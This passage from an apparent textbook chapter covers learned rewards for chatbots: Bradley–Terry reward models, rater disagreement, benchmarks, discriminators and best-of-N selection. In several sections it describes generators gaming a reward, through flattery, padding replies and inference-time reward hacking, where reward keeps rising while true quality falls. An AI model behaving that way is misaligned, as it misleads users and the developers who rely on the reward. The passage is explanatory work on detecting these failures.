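which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.6$. That gives $d=\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5=0.405$. If B beats the shrug, reply C, in 80 of 100 comparisons, the gap between those two is $\ln 4=1.386$. With C's score set at 0, B has 1.386 and A has 1.792. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win 86% of the time, because $\sigma(1.792)=0.857$. In betting terms, odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1.

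Comparisons remove differences in how raters use a scale, but they don't correct for what raters like. If raters prefer flattery, the flattering reply still gets the highest score.

Setting C to 0 was arbitrary. If C had 10, B had 11.386 and A had 11.792, the gaps, and therefore the loss, would be the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, gives the general result that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. So if reply A scores 1.8 and a lasagne recipe for another user scores 0.9, the recipe isn't necessarily worse. The arbitrary constant is harmless in reinforcement learning with a baseline for each context, because the baseline removes it, but it would mislead a developer who used the raw score as a pass mark.

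The formula also assumes that each annotator sees a reply's true value plus a personal bias and picks the reply with the higher sum (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). The biases must all follow one specific bell-like curve with the same spread. Real raters also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, however large the gap.

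Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the assumptions fail, training still finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs that raters compared. The choice of pairs therefore affects the reward. The comparisons also have to link all the replies. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data can't show how A and B rank against C and D, so the network's ranking depends on what it learned elsewhere.

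In their analysis, the formula fits exactly when the winning replies come from one source and the losing replies come independently from another. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the first source to its probability under the second. With human replies as the winners and machine replies as the losers, the same loss trains a discriminator.

### What a choice leaves out

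The gap of 0.405 between A and B reflects only how many raters chose A, not how strongly they felt. The 60 might find A slightly more pleasant, while the other 40 think it could seriously harm someone. A score from 1 to 5 would record some of that difference in strength.

Bai and colleagues' interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to infer this strength from response times, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using only 61% to 83% as much data.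 Real response times also depend on how long the replies take to read.

Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer a reply, and this matters most when training has to trade one prompt off against another. Correcting a factual error in one answer and polishing the style of another each count as one win. Whitfill (2025) proves in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method relying on choices alone can systematically find the model people would like best. To address this, Whitfill collected 25,000 judgements of what people would be willing to pay. Models trained with these judgements did better on later benchmarks than models trained only on choices.

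A comparison also doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable. If both replies give the trader terrible advice, one of them still wins. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a third option, rejecting everything on offer, and fix its score at zero:

$$R(x,y)=\log\frac{P(\text{choose }y)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

If raters who saw only reply C accepted it a quarter of the time, its score would be $\ln(0.25/0.75)=-1.10$, and the minus sign would mark it as unacceptable. An ordinary reward model has no such zero point. In best-of-N, where the software samples N replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen reply may therefore be only the least bad. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable replies selected more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, and a threshold based on the new score cut such failures by 70%. They reported these gains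 on a film-review task, so the figures may not carry over to conversation. HelpSteer2, a widely used set of rated replies, already has a label for pairs in which neither reply is valid, but its creators used it only to discard those pairs.

### How often raters agree

Two people choosing between two replies at random would agree half the time. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters read emotional conversations and agreed on the better reply in 57.6% of cases on average, and one pair agreed in only 49.1%. Experts comparing research reports agreed more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

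People don't always agree with their own earlier choices either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent where they had first called a reply much better (73.9%) than where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). This gives some support to Bai and colleagues' decision to drop the weakest preferences.

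A reward model's accuracy can exceed the 71.4% agreement between experts that the work on research reports treats as a practical upper limit. If 83 of every 100 experts prefer the same reply in each pair, two random experts will agree only 72% of the time, because either may be in the minority. A model that always picks the more popular reply will agree with a random expert 83% of the time.

Better training for raters would remove only some of their disagreement, because even careful raters will prefer replies of different lengths. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. Raters took opposite sides, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of all pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these disputes and often found more than one cause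 per pair. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disputes, while errors in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%. Other disputes concerned formatting, or requests that people could reasonably read in two ways.

### What one score does to a divided crowd

A Bradley–Terry reward gives each reply a single score, even when raters disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and complete freedom to set each score, the reward ranks replies by their Borda score. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another reply drawn at random from the pool. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved the ranking result for raters whose choices depend on information the model doesn't have, such as who they are.

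Under this rule, a reply can score lower than one it beats in direct comparisons. Suppose the developers now run the missing comparison, and A beats C in only 55 of 100 cases instead of the predicted 86, because many raters find flattery worse than a shrug. A still beats both B and C. But A has won 115 of its 200 comparisons and B has won 120, so B gets the higher score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 52% of the time, although A won 60 of their 100 direct comparisons.

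Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the ranking rule to one that counts how many rivals a reply beats. A beats two and B beats one, so A ranks first. This data-cleaning step, which few people would think of as a moral decision, may determine whether the trader gets flattery or sound advice.

The ranking also depends on which replies are in the pool. If we add a paraphrase of B that ties with B and does as well as B against the other replies, then counting every vote, A wins 175 of 300 comparisons and B wins 170. A overtakes B, though no rater has changed their mind. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so a reward may partly reflect how often each answer appeared in the sample.

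Borda scores favour replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, which helps B in the trader's case. Critics of the rule say that it gives bland options an advantage, and learned rewards were supposed to make replies less bland.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models also hide disagreement among raters. The models' scores for two replies differed about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote. A model trained on majority labels favoured one reply with an average probability of 0.66 where most raters had called a tie, compared with 0.79 where they agreed on a winner. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply, which can at least be used to identify where people are likely to disagree.

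### Checks before training

The basic check of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, which is the share in which the reply that raters chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Developers should also check whether the size of the score gap predicts how often raters chose the higher-scoring reply. Among pairs with a gap of 1.386, for example, they should have chosen it about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues' reward model passed this second check when trained on helpfulness data alone, but was slightly under-confident when they added harmlessness data.

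A reward model can be accurate on average but less accurate on high-scoring replies, which matter most because reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards them. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they looked only at pairs in which both replies scored highly. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them.

Their reward model also scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people averaged 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all of one kind. For example, when a user asked how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a fluent answer with wrong figures to an honest "I don't know". It may have failed so badly because it had learned only from machine-written replies, whereas the researchers had written the fluent answer themselves.

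Developers can look for such faults before training exposes them by changing one thing in a reply that shouldn't affect its quality and comparing the two scores. Bai and colleagues wrote sentences such as "The CEO was a lady" for 76 occupations, using matching male and female words. Scores varied about as much between words for the same gender as between genders, so this test showed no clear bias.

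The same method works for length and tone. A developer could add two sentences to reply B that carry no information, or give the same candid advice more warmly, and repeat this over a few hundred prompts. If padding raises the reward by 0.4 on average, that equals the gap between A and B implied by the raters' 60–40 preference on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the generator will probably learn to pad.

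Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a similar check for flattery, which compares the average reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief to that of replies that correct it. Developers can also inspect the comparisons themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far replies in three datasets went along with the user. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it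 was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So how much raters favor agreement can depend heavily on who they are and what they are asked.

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. The reward model usually has to score one good reply above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. One part asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between right answers such as "red" and "green". When the benchmark came out, the best model averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether replies followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

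The other parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. These are useful to test, and Malik and colleagues chose them because the answers are fairly objective. None tests whether a reply would console someone or give the trader good advice.

### Whether the scores predict the result of training

Reward models' benchmark scores predict their best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

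Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well than those of best-of-N. The same team trained a generator against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common refinement of the policy gradient. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest scorers did badly because the team had built them from a different fine-tuned model than the generator, though both came from the same original model. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the generator, while best-of-N leaves it unchanged.

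Two other results also suggest that a reward model's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how good a generator it will train. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge and that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the generator kept improving with one reward model and its quality collapsed with the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of NVIDIA models, reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily give a better generator. The reward model's size helped more. One with 7 billion parameters tended to drive up the length of replies, whereas one with 72 billion kept length much more stable and gave the best results once the evaluation had corrected for style.

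*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between benchmark and PPO results for rewards meant to fit individual users. The rank correlation was 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. All three figures are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked, so they are weak evidence for preferring one benchmark to another.

A benchmark can therefore help developers reject bad reward models, but it helps little in choosing among decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own generator's starting model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. Even then, developers can learn more from a short trial run, with people comparing the generator's replies before and after, than from another point of benchmark accuracy.

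## Training a discriminator to tell human replies from machine replies

To train a discriminator, developers take recorded conversations between people, have the generator reply to the same messages, and label each reply as human or machine. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models partly on human demonstrations, builds its discriminator much like a reward model, by adding a new output layer to the language model that also serves as the generator.

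The idea comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each improving until nobody can tell the forgeries from real money. The discriminator could show the generator how to adjust its output slightly to look more real. This is harder with text because a word can't be adjusted slightly. Li et al. (2017) therefore used the discriminator's output as a reward and trained the generator with REINFORCE, which needs only a numerical score.

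### What the score measures

For a given conversation, let $h(y)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $y$, and $g(y)$ the probability that the generator does. The discriminator's output $D(y)$ is its estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. If half the training replies are human, training maximises

$$\sum_y\big[h(y)\log D(y)+g(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\big]$$

which rewards a high $D$ on human replies and a low $D$ on generated ones. A discriminator flexible enough to score every reply separately can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The slope of a term is zero where

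$$\frac{h(y)}{D(y)}-\frac{g(y)}{1-D(y)}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(y)=\frac{h(y)}{h(y)+g(y)}$$

This is a maximum, because the slope falls as $D$ rises. Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)}=\log h(y)-\log g(y)$$

This is the same log ratio that came up earlier for Bradley–Terry training with human winners and machine losers.

Suppose that people and the generator answer the lucky trader with the following probabilities.

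| Reply | People | Generator | $D^*$ | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 |
| B, candid | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| C, a shrug | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | +1.95 |

Reply B, the one the trader needs, scores only 0.33 because the generator gives it twice as often as people do. If the generator gave B only 5% of the time, the same reply would score 0.80. The score shows whether the generator uses a reply more or less often than people do, so it goes out of date as the generator changes, and most methods keep retraining the discriminator. If the generator matched people exactly, every reply would score 0.5 and the reward would provide no further training signal.

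Even this ideal discriminator classifies only 80% of replies correctly. It labels C as human and A and B as generated, which is right for 70% of the human replies and 90% of the generator's.

Real discriminators only approximate the ideal one. Most recorded messages have only one human reply, so the network has to estimate $h$ from similar conversations. The proof also leaves $D$ undefined for replies that neither people nor the generator ever produce. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks points out that training never covers such cases, so the discriminator's output for them could be anything. This matters when that output is used as a reward, because reinforcement learning can lead the generator to replies it has never produced before.

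The mix of human and generated replies in the training data also affects the scores, though less seriously. With three generated replies for every human one, C's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.70. The log ratio of every reply would fall by $\ln 3$, so the ranking would stay the same.

### The 2017 training loop

Li and colleagues trained both networks separately before letting them interact. The generator learned by imitation from film subtitles. The discriminator learned from human replies and the generator's own. Half of the generated replies came from random sampling, and the other half from a search that used the team's earlier remedy for dullness, which ranks replies by how specific they are to the message. Training then repeated three steps:

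1. Take a real exchange, have the generator reply to the same message, and update the discriminator with the human reply as a positive example and the generated one as a negative example. Do this five times.
2. Sample a new reply from the generator, use the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it as the reward, and update the generator with REINFORCE.
3. Update the generator again, this time by ordinary imitation of the human reply to that message.

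The first step, which updates the discriminator, runs five times as often as the others so that the discriminator can keep up with the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the discriminator stays close to ideal as long as the generator changes slowly enough. They used only one discriminator update per generator update for images.

The third step guards against the instability mentioned earlier. If the generator gets worse for a few batches, the discriminator soon identifies almost all of its replies as machine-written. Suppose two sampled replies have rewards of 0.01 and 0.02, and the baseline is 0.015. The weights in the update are −0.005 and +0.005, so the generator learns almost nothing from these replies, but it can still learn from the human reply. Li and colleagues also proposed a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply, and the generator imitates it only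 if the score is above the baseline.

Besides using the learned reward, the team discouraged dull replies by removing very short replies from the training data, giving less weight to replies made of common words, and penalising repeated words when generating text. They did this for both the standard and the adversarial generators, so these measures don't explain the difference between the two.

### Rewarding part of a reply

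In plain REINFORCE, every token in a reply has the same reward. Li and colleagues give the example of a generator that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". The reward is low, so the update makes "I" less likely along with "don't" and "know", although "I" is also how "I am John" begins. They therefore gave each partial reply its own reward and baseline:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(D(x,y_{1:t})-b(x,y_{1:t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})$$

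Here $y_{1:t}$ is the reply up to its $t$-th token, and the other symbols are as in the earlier formula for REINFORCE.

A discriminator trained on complete replies can't reliably score a fragment. One solution is Monte Carlo search, in which the generator completes the fragment five times at random and the reward is the average score of the five replies. Some completions of "I" will be good, but most completions of "I don't" will be evasive, so the penalty falls mainly on "don't". But a 20-token reply requires 100 complete samples. One batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor, so the team had to spread the work over eight.

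The other solution is to train the discriminator on fragments of replies. Fragments of the same reply share their first words, and a discriminator trained on every fragment overfits to those words, so the team used one random fragment from each reply. This method was much faster than Monte Carlo search, but it made the discriminator less accurate, and Monte Carlo search gave better results when there was time for it.

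Ludwig (2017), in *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents*, avoided reinforcement learning. The discriminator classifies one token at a time, and its input includes the generator's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the chosen one. Because these probabilities can change gradually, the discriminator's feedback can train the generator directly, as it does with images. But human-written words don't come with such probabilities, so the discriminator may be able to identify human text without learning anything about conversation.

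### Judges and evaluators disagree

Li and colleagues had three crowdworkers compare each of 200 pairs of replies, one from the adversarial generator and one from the earlier method for avoiding dull replies. The judges preferred the adversarial reply 62% of the time and the other 18%, and the rest were ties. When each generator held three-turn conversations with a copy of itself, judges preferred the adversarial one's conversations 72% of the time and the other's 10%. The hand-written rewards of 2016 had done equally well on conversations but had barely improved single replies, which is where the learned reward had its main advantage. The same method gave no clear improvement in early machine translation experiments, and the team suspected that it helps most when a message has many acceptable answers.

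The judges compared one machine's replies with another's, which doesn't show whether either machine could pass for a person. To test that, the team trained a new classifier, the evaluator, on replies from humans and from the finished generator, then measured the evaluator's error rate on new examples. This rate, which they called adversarial success, would be 50% if the two kinds of reply were indistinguishable.

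| How the generator produced replies | Adversarial success | Accuracy, machine versus random |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, search for the likeliest reply | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Imitation, likeliest token each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Imitation, reranked for fit with the message | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Imitation, penalty for generic replies | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| Imitation, random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
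| Adversarial training, rewards for partial replies | 9.8% | 95.2% |

The best adversarial generator fooled the evaluator less than 10% of the time, even though it had been trained to fool a similar classifier. It did so only 2.5 percentage points more often than the reranked generator. The judges saw a much bigger difference between the two, presumably because one reply can be far more interesting than another and still be obviously machine-made.

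Random sampling had a success rate of 37%, far higher than that of adversarial training, but many of the sampled replies were irrelevant or ungrammatical. One answered a remark about a medical test with "objects pick objects up" and then repeated the word "objects". Searching for the most likely reply produces the same few phrases much more often than people use them, which helps identify the replies as machine-written. Sampling brings the frequencies of words and phrases closer to those in human text, whether or not the reply makes sense.

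To catch this, Li and colleagues added a test in which a classifier tells the generator's replies from random human replies taken from other conversations. Accuracy was about 95% for the best adversarial generator and 68% for sampling, so the sampled replies often looked no more relevant than something said in another conversation. High accuracy is less informative, because a generator that always said "I don't know" would be easy to tell from random human replies and would also score very well. The two measures therefore make sense only together.

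### Testing the tester

An evaluator that guesses at random has an error rate of 50%, which would make any generator look human. Li and colleagues therefore checked each type of evaluator on four tasks with known answers. In the first task, the examples labelled human and machine were all written by humans, and in the second they were all generated by machine, so accuracy should have been 50% in both. In the other two, the evaluator had to tell real conversations from ones altered by putting in random lines or by replacing the reply with the line that came after it. A perfect evaluator would score 100% on these.

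The average gap between the evaluator's error rate and the correct rate was 0.232 for a simple classifier based on single words and 0.193 for the neural network the team used for its main results. A combination of methods lowered the gap to 0.152, but the team preferred the network because it was simpler to train as a whole.

A gap of 0.193 is large. If the network scored the expected 50% on the first two tasks, as almost any classifier would on fresh data, it must have been wrong about 39% of the time on the other two, where guessing gives a 50% error rate. The network could hardly tell a fitting reply from an unfitting one. This makes the 2.5-point lead in adversarial success hard to interpret, and suggests that the 95% accuracy in the machine-versus-random test came mostly from the generator's style rather than the relevance of its replies.

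Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, had found similar problems with emails. They trained a discriminator on human replies and on samples from the model behind Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers. It was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 62.8% that Li's evaluator achieved on sampled replies. It detected two known faults in the model's replies, which were too short and said "Thank you" too often. But it relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies even when they were incoherent. For a question about a party on Sunday, it ranked "Ya" first, while the generator ranked "Yes" first. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a generator that fooled the discriminator more often.

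### How well current detectors do

Researchers still test generated replies by training a classifier to tell them from human ones. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trains a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated social-media replies, averages its accuracy over three runs, and treats 50% accuracy as successful mimicry.

Current detectors can also pick up differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of text chats in which a questioner talked to a person in one chat and a machine in the other. The questioners correctly identified the human 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model given only the transcripts and instructions, was correct 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, was correct 89% of the time.

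GPTZero responds to different features of a reply than Opus and the human judges do. When a prompt told the machine to act like an introverted student, Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero reached only 59% on ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s that Opus identified every time. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of popular language models, which ELIZA's replies lack. A generator trained against such a detector could therefore keep increasing its reward by removing traces that users would not have noticed.

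Asking a language model to judge whether text sounds human may work even worse as a reward. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that the reward from such a judge kept rising while the generator's replies became strange. The team then trained its own classifier and set the reward to 1 if the classifier rated the reply more likely human than machine, and 0 otherwise. This binary reward is simple but discards information. In the trader's case, C would get 1, while A and B would both get 0, even though B is twice as likely as A to be human.

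### Choosing the negative examples

A discriminator can also learn from negative examples that people wrote. If these are random replies from other conversations, the generator's probability $g(y)$ in the formula gives way to $h_{\text{all}}(y)$, the probability that people say $y$ in conversation generally:

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)}=\log h(y)-\log h_{\text{all}}(y)$$

A reply now scores well if it is more common after this message than after others. "I don't know" fits almost any message, so its score is near 0.5. The score is close to the measure of specificity used in the earlier remedy for dull replies. It can show whether a reply fits the conversation, but not whether it reads like machine text, because people wrote all the examples.

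*A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) built a reward for whole conversations from about 18,000 chats between people. Each chat was copied several times, with one speaker's replies replaced by random ones in the first turn of one copy, the first two turns of the next, and so on. Each original reply counted as +1 and each random one as −1, so an eight-turn conversation with three replaced replies scored 5 − 3 = 2. This gave 149,308 scored conversations without anyone rating a reply.

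A neural network then learned to predict the scores. It did best when given the last 25 sentences and poorly when given only one or three. The researchers took this as evidence that conversational agents need a long history. Part of the effect comes from how the data was made, though. The replacements start at the beginning of the conversation, so a network given only the end usually receives none of them.

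In a follow-up, *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 15 people rated 500 conversations for fluency, engagement and consistency. The predicted rewards had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with the average ratings, far above the 0.40 that Serban's team reached with crowd labels. But this test was much easier, because every reply was a real sentence by a person and the conversations ranged from fully original to fully random. Almost anyone can tell that "do you like dogs?" is a poor response to a remark about letting a child watch horror films. The result is weak evidence of how well the method would rank a generator's replies when all of them are on topic.

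The chatbots trained with this reward had to find the original reply among 20 candidates. In new conversations, a single chatbot chose correctly 8% of the time, against 5% for guessing. A group of 100 chatbots, each trained on similar conversations, reached 32%. They did far better on conversations from their training data, so they had largely memorised the answers despite the accurate reward.

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained discriminators on Reddit replies, using random replies and machine-generated replies as negative examples. A discriminator trained only against random replies was poor at telling human replies from generated ones, while one trained against both kinds did well at detecting both. The positive examples were 5.3 million highly rated replies, so the discriminator also learned something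 about what Reddit users like.

If a discriminator will serve as a reward, it makes sense to train it to reject both machine-generated replies and human replies drawn at random from other conversations. It needs the generated replies to learn the generator's faults. But style is often enough to identify those replies, so a discriminator trained without the random ones may ignore the conversation.

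Developers also have to choose which messages the generator replies to. Li and colleagues had it answer messages written by people. Ludwig had it answer its own lines instead, to prepare it for messages unlike those in the training data. But the discriminator then sees machine-written messages before machine-written replies and human messages before human replies, so it can identify the source from the message alone, however good the reply is.

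### Judging a whole task

*Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) applied the method to an agent that finds restaurants. The agent chose actions, such as confirming the type of food, but did not write the sentences. The discriminator took the whole conversation as input, including a summary of the database results, and its estimate of the probability of success was the agent's only reward.

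The researchers first trained the discriminator on 500 successful conversations and 500 random ones, both drawn from recorded and simulated calls. The agent then practised with a simulated user. After each batch of conversations, the agent learned from the discriminator's scores, and the discriminator learned to tell the agent's new conversations from the successful examples. The discriminator scored each conversation at the end, and each turn received 5% less credit than the one after it, so the first of eight turns received about 70% of the score. *DIAL* (2025), which trains simulated users, assigns credit more precisely by rewarding each message for how much it changes the discriminator's prediction.

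After 6,000 practice conversations with the discriminator's reward, the agent's success rate was 7.4% higher than after imitation alone. With a hand-written reward, the gain was 4.2%. The hand-written reward gave a point for each user requirement the agent understood correctly, so an agent could earn points in a conversation that failed. An agent that learned from the true outcome of each conversation did much better than the one with the hand-written reward. The discriminator's reward made training less stable because it kept changing. All these success rates come from simulated users, so they don't show how real callers would have fared.

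The discriminator also needed a lot of labelled data, even for the simple task of finding a restaurant. Its scores were useless for training with 100 successful conversations and brought no real improvement with 250, but results got better as the number rose towards 1,000. A person or an automatic check has to confirm that each of these conversations succeeded.

Even then, the discriminator could penalise good conversations. During practice it treated all the agent's new conversations as negative examples, including those in which the user got everything they had asked for. A good approach that didn't resemble the original examples was therefore likely to receive a low reward. Liu and Lane addressed this by adding user-approved conversations to the positive examples. In simulations where users gave such feedback in 10% or 20% of conversations, the agent's success rate rose further.

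## Using a learned reward to steer the generator

Developers can use a reward model's scores to improve an agent without changing its generator. In best-of-N, the generator writes N replies to each message and the software sends the user the highest-scoring one. Developers can also train the generator on the scores, using either new replies it writes during training or replies from recorded conversations. These methods differ in cost and in how easily developers can undo a mistake in the reward.

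### Choosing the best of several replies

Suppose the generator answers the lucky trader as before, with the flattering reply A 50% of the time, the candid reply B 40% and the shrug, reply C, 10%. The reward model fitted to raters' comparisons scores them 1.792, 1.386 and 0. If we draw N samples and select the one with the highest score, the selected reply is A whenever at least one sample is A, which has probability $1-0.5^N$. That is 75% for two samples and 94% for four. With four samples, B is selected only 6% of the time.

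Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Raters preferred A to B by 60 to 40, but best-of-N would choose A just as often if they had preferred it by 99 to 1. Soft best-of-N instead picks a sample with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reply's score. If the samples are one A and one B and $\lambda=1$, it picks A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With a large $\lambda$, it behaves like ordinary best-of-N.

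Best-of-N needs no further training, and developers can switch it off or replace the reward model at any time. But the generator must write N replies to every message for as long as the service runs. The method also can only choose among the replies the generator writes, a limit that reranking had in 2015 too.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried selecting replies with a learned reward on Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They had fine-tuned the generator on novels because ordinary conversations had made it bland. The reward model learned from a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, using signals that users give without being asked, such as whether they sent another message or pressed the button for a different reply. The team chose selection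 over PPO because it let them quickly test whether the reward was any good.

In live tests, adding a reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Results improved steadily with more training data, and with 24 million examples even a small reward model made conversations about 50% longer. Part of the gain in length is expected because the reward model predicted whether users would continue, and Saleh's one-question agent also had long conversations. The return rate is better evidence that people enjoyed the app. It doesn't show that the conversations benefited them, since flattery, such as calling a trader gifted, might also bring users back.

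The main risk comes from a large N, because each score is partly quality and partly error, and the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error in the reply's favour. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. In the usual bad case, quality rises and then falls, while the reward keeps rising.

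Theorists disagree about how serious this is. An earlier analysis found that best-of-N falls short of the best possible average quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that researchers should instead measure how often the chosen reply beats an ordinary one, because nobody observes average quality when people only compare replies. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if developers choose N well and the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary replies correctly. They agree that too large an N still leads to reward hacking.

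Their argument applies better to small talk than to advice, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a disastrous one as equal losses. Choosing N well also requires a measure of quality other than the reward. For example, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak needs true quality scores as well as the reward model's scores.

### Training on fresh replies

Policy-gradient training moves computation from use to training, so the trained generator needs only one sample per message. The training takes a lot of computation, however. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days to train one version of Meta's chatbot on hearts, helpfulness and safety. They combined training with selection. The generator wrote four replies to each prompt, and they used the selected reply for the update.

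Scoring fresh replies lets the reward model evaluate what the generator writes now. Training can then correct a new bad habit, provided the reward model gives it low scores. If the habit scores highly instead, training spreads it to every conversation, and developers have to retrain the generator or go back to an older copy.

If the reward depends on how the conversation continues, something must also respond to the newly generated replies. Saleh and colleagues had a fixed copy of the generator play the user, and limited each side to three turns because longer conversations tended to drift off topic.

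The updates are also noisy. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for tasks such as booking. They warn that plain REINFORCE can diverge when the agent chooses each token from a vocabulary as large as theirs, which had more than 30,000 tokens. They replaced the sampled tokens with smooth mixtures of all possible tokens, so that the reward model could indicate how to adjust each probability, much as Ludwig had done with a discriminator. They also added a term that kept the agent close to the recorded replies, giving more weight to those with high rewards.

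### What the KL penalty does to the probabilities

Most such training for conversation includes a KL penalty. For a given context, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the trained generator gives reply $y$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference model. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

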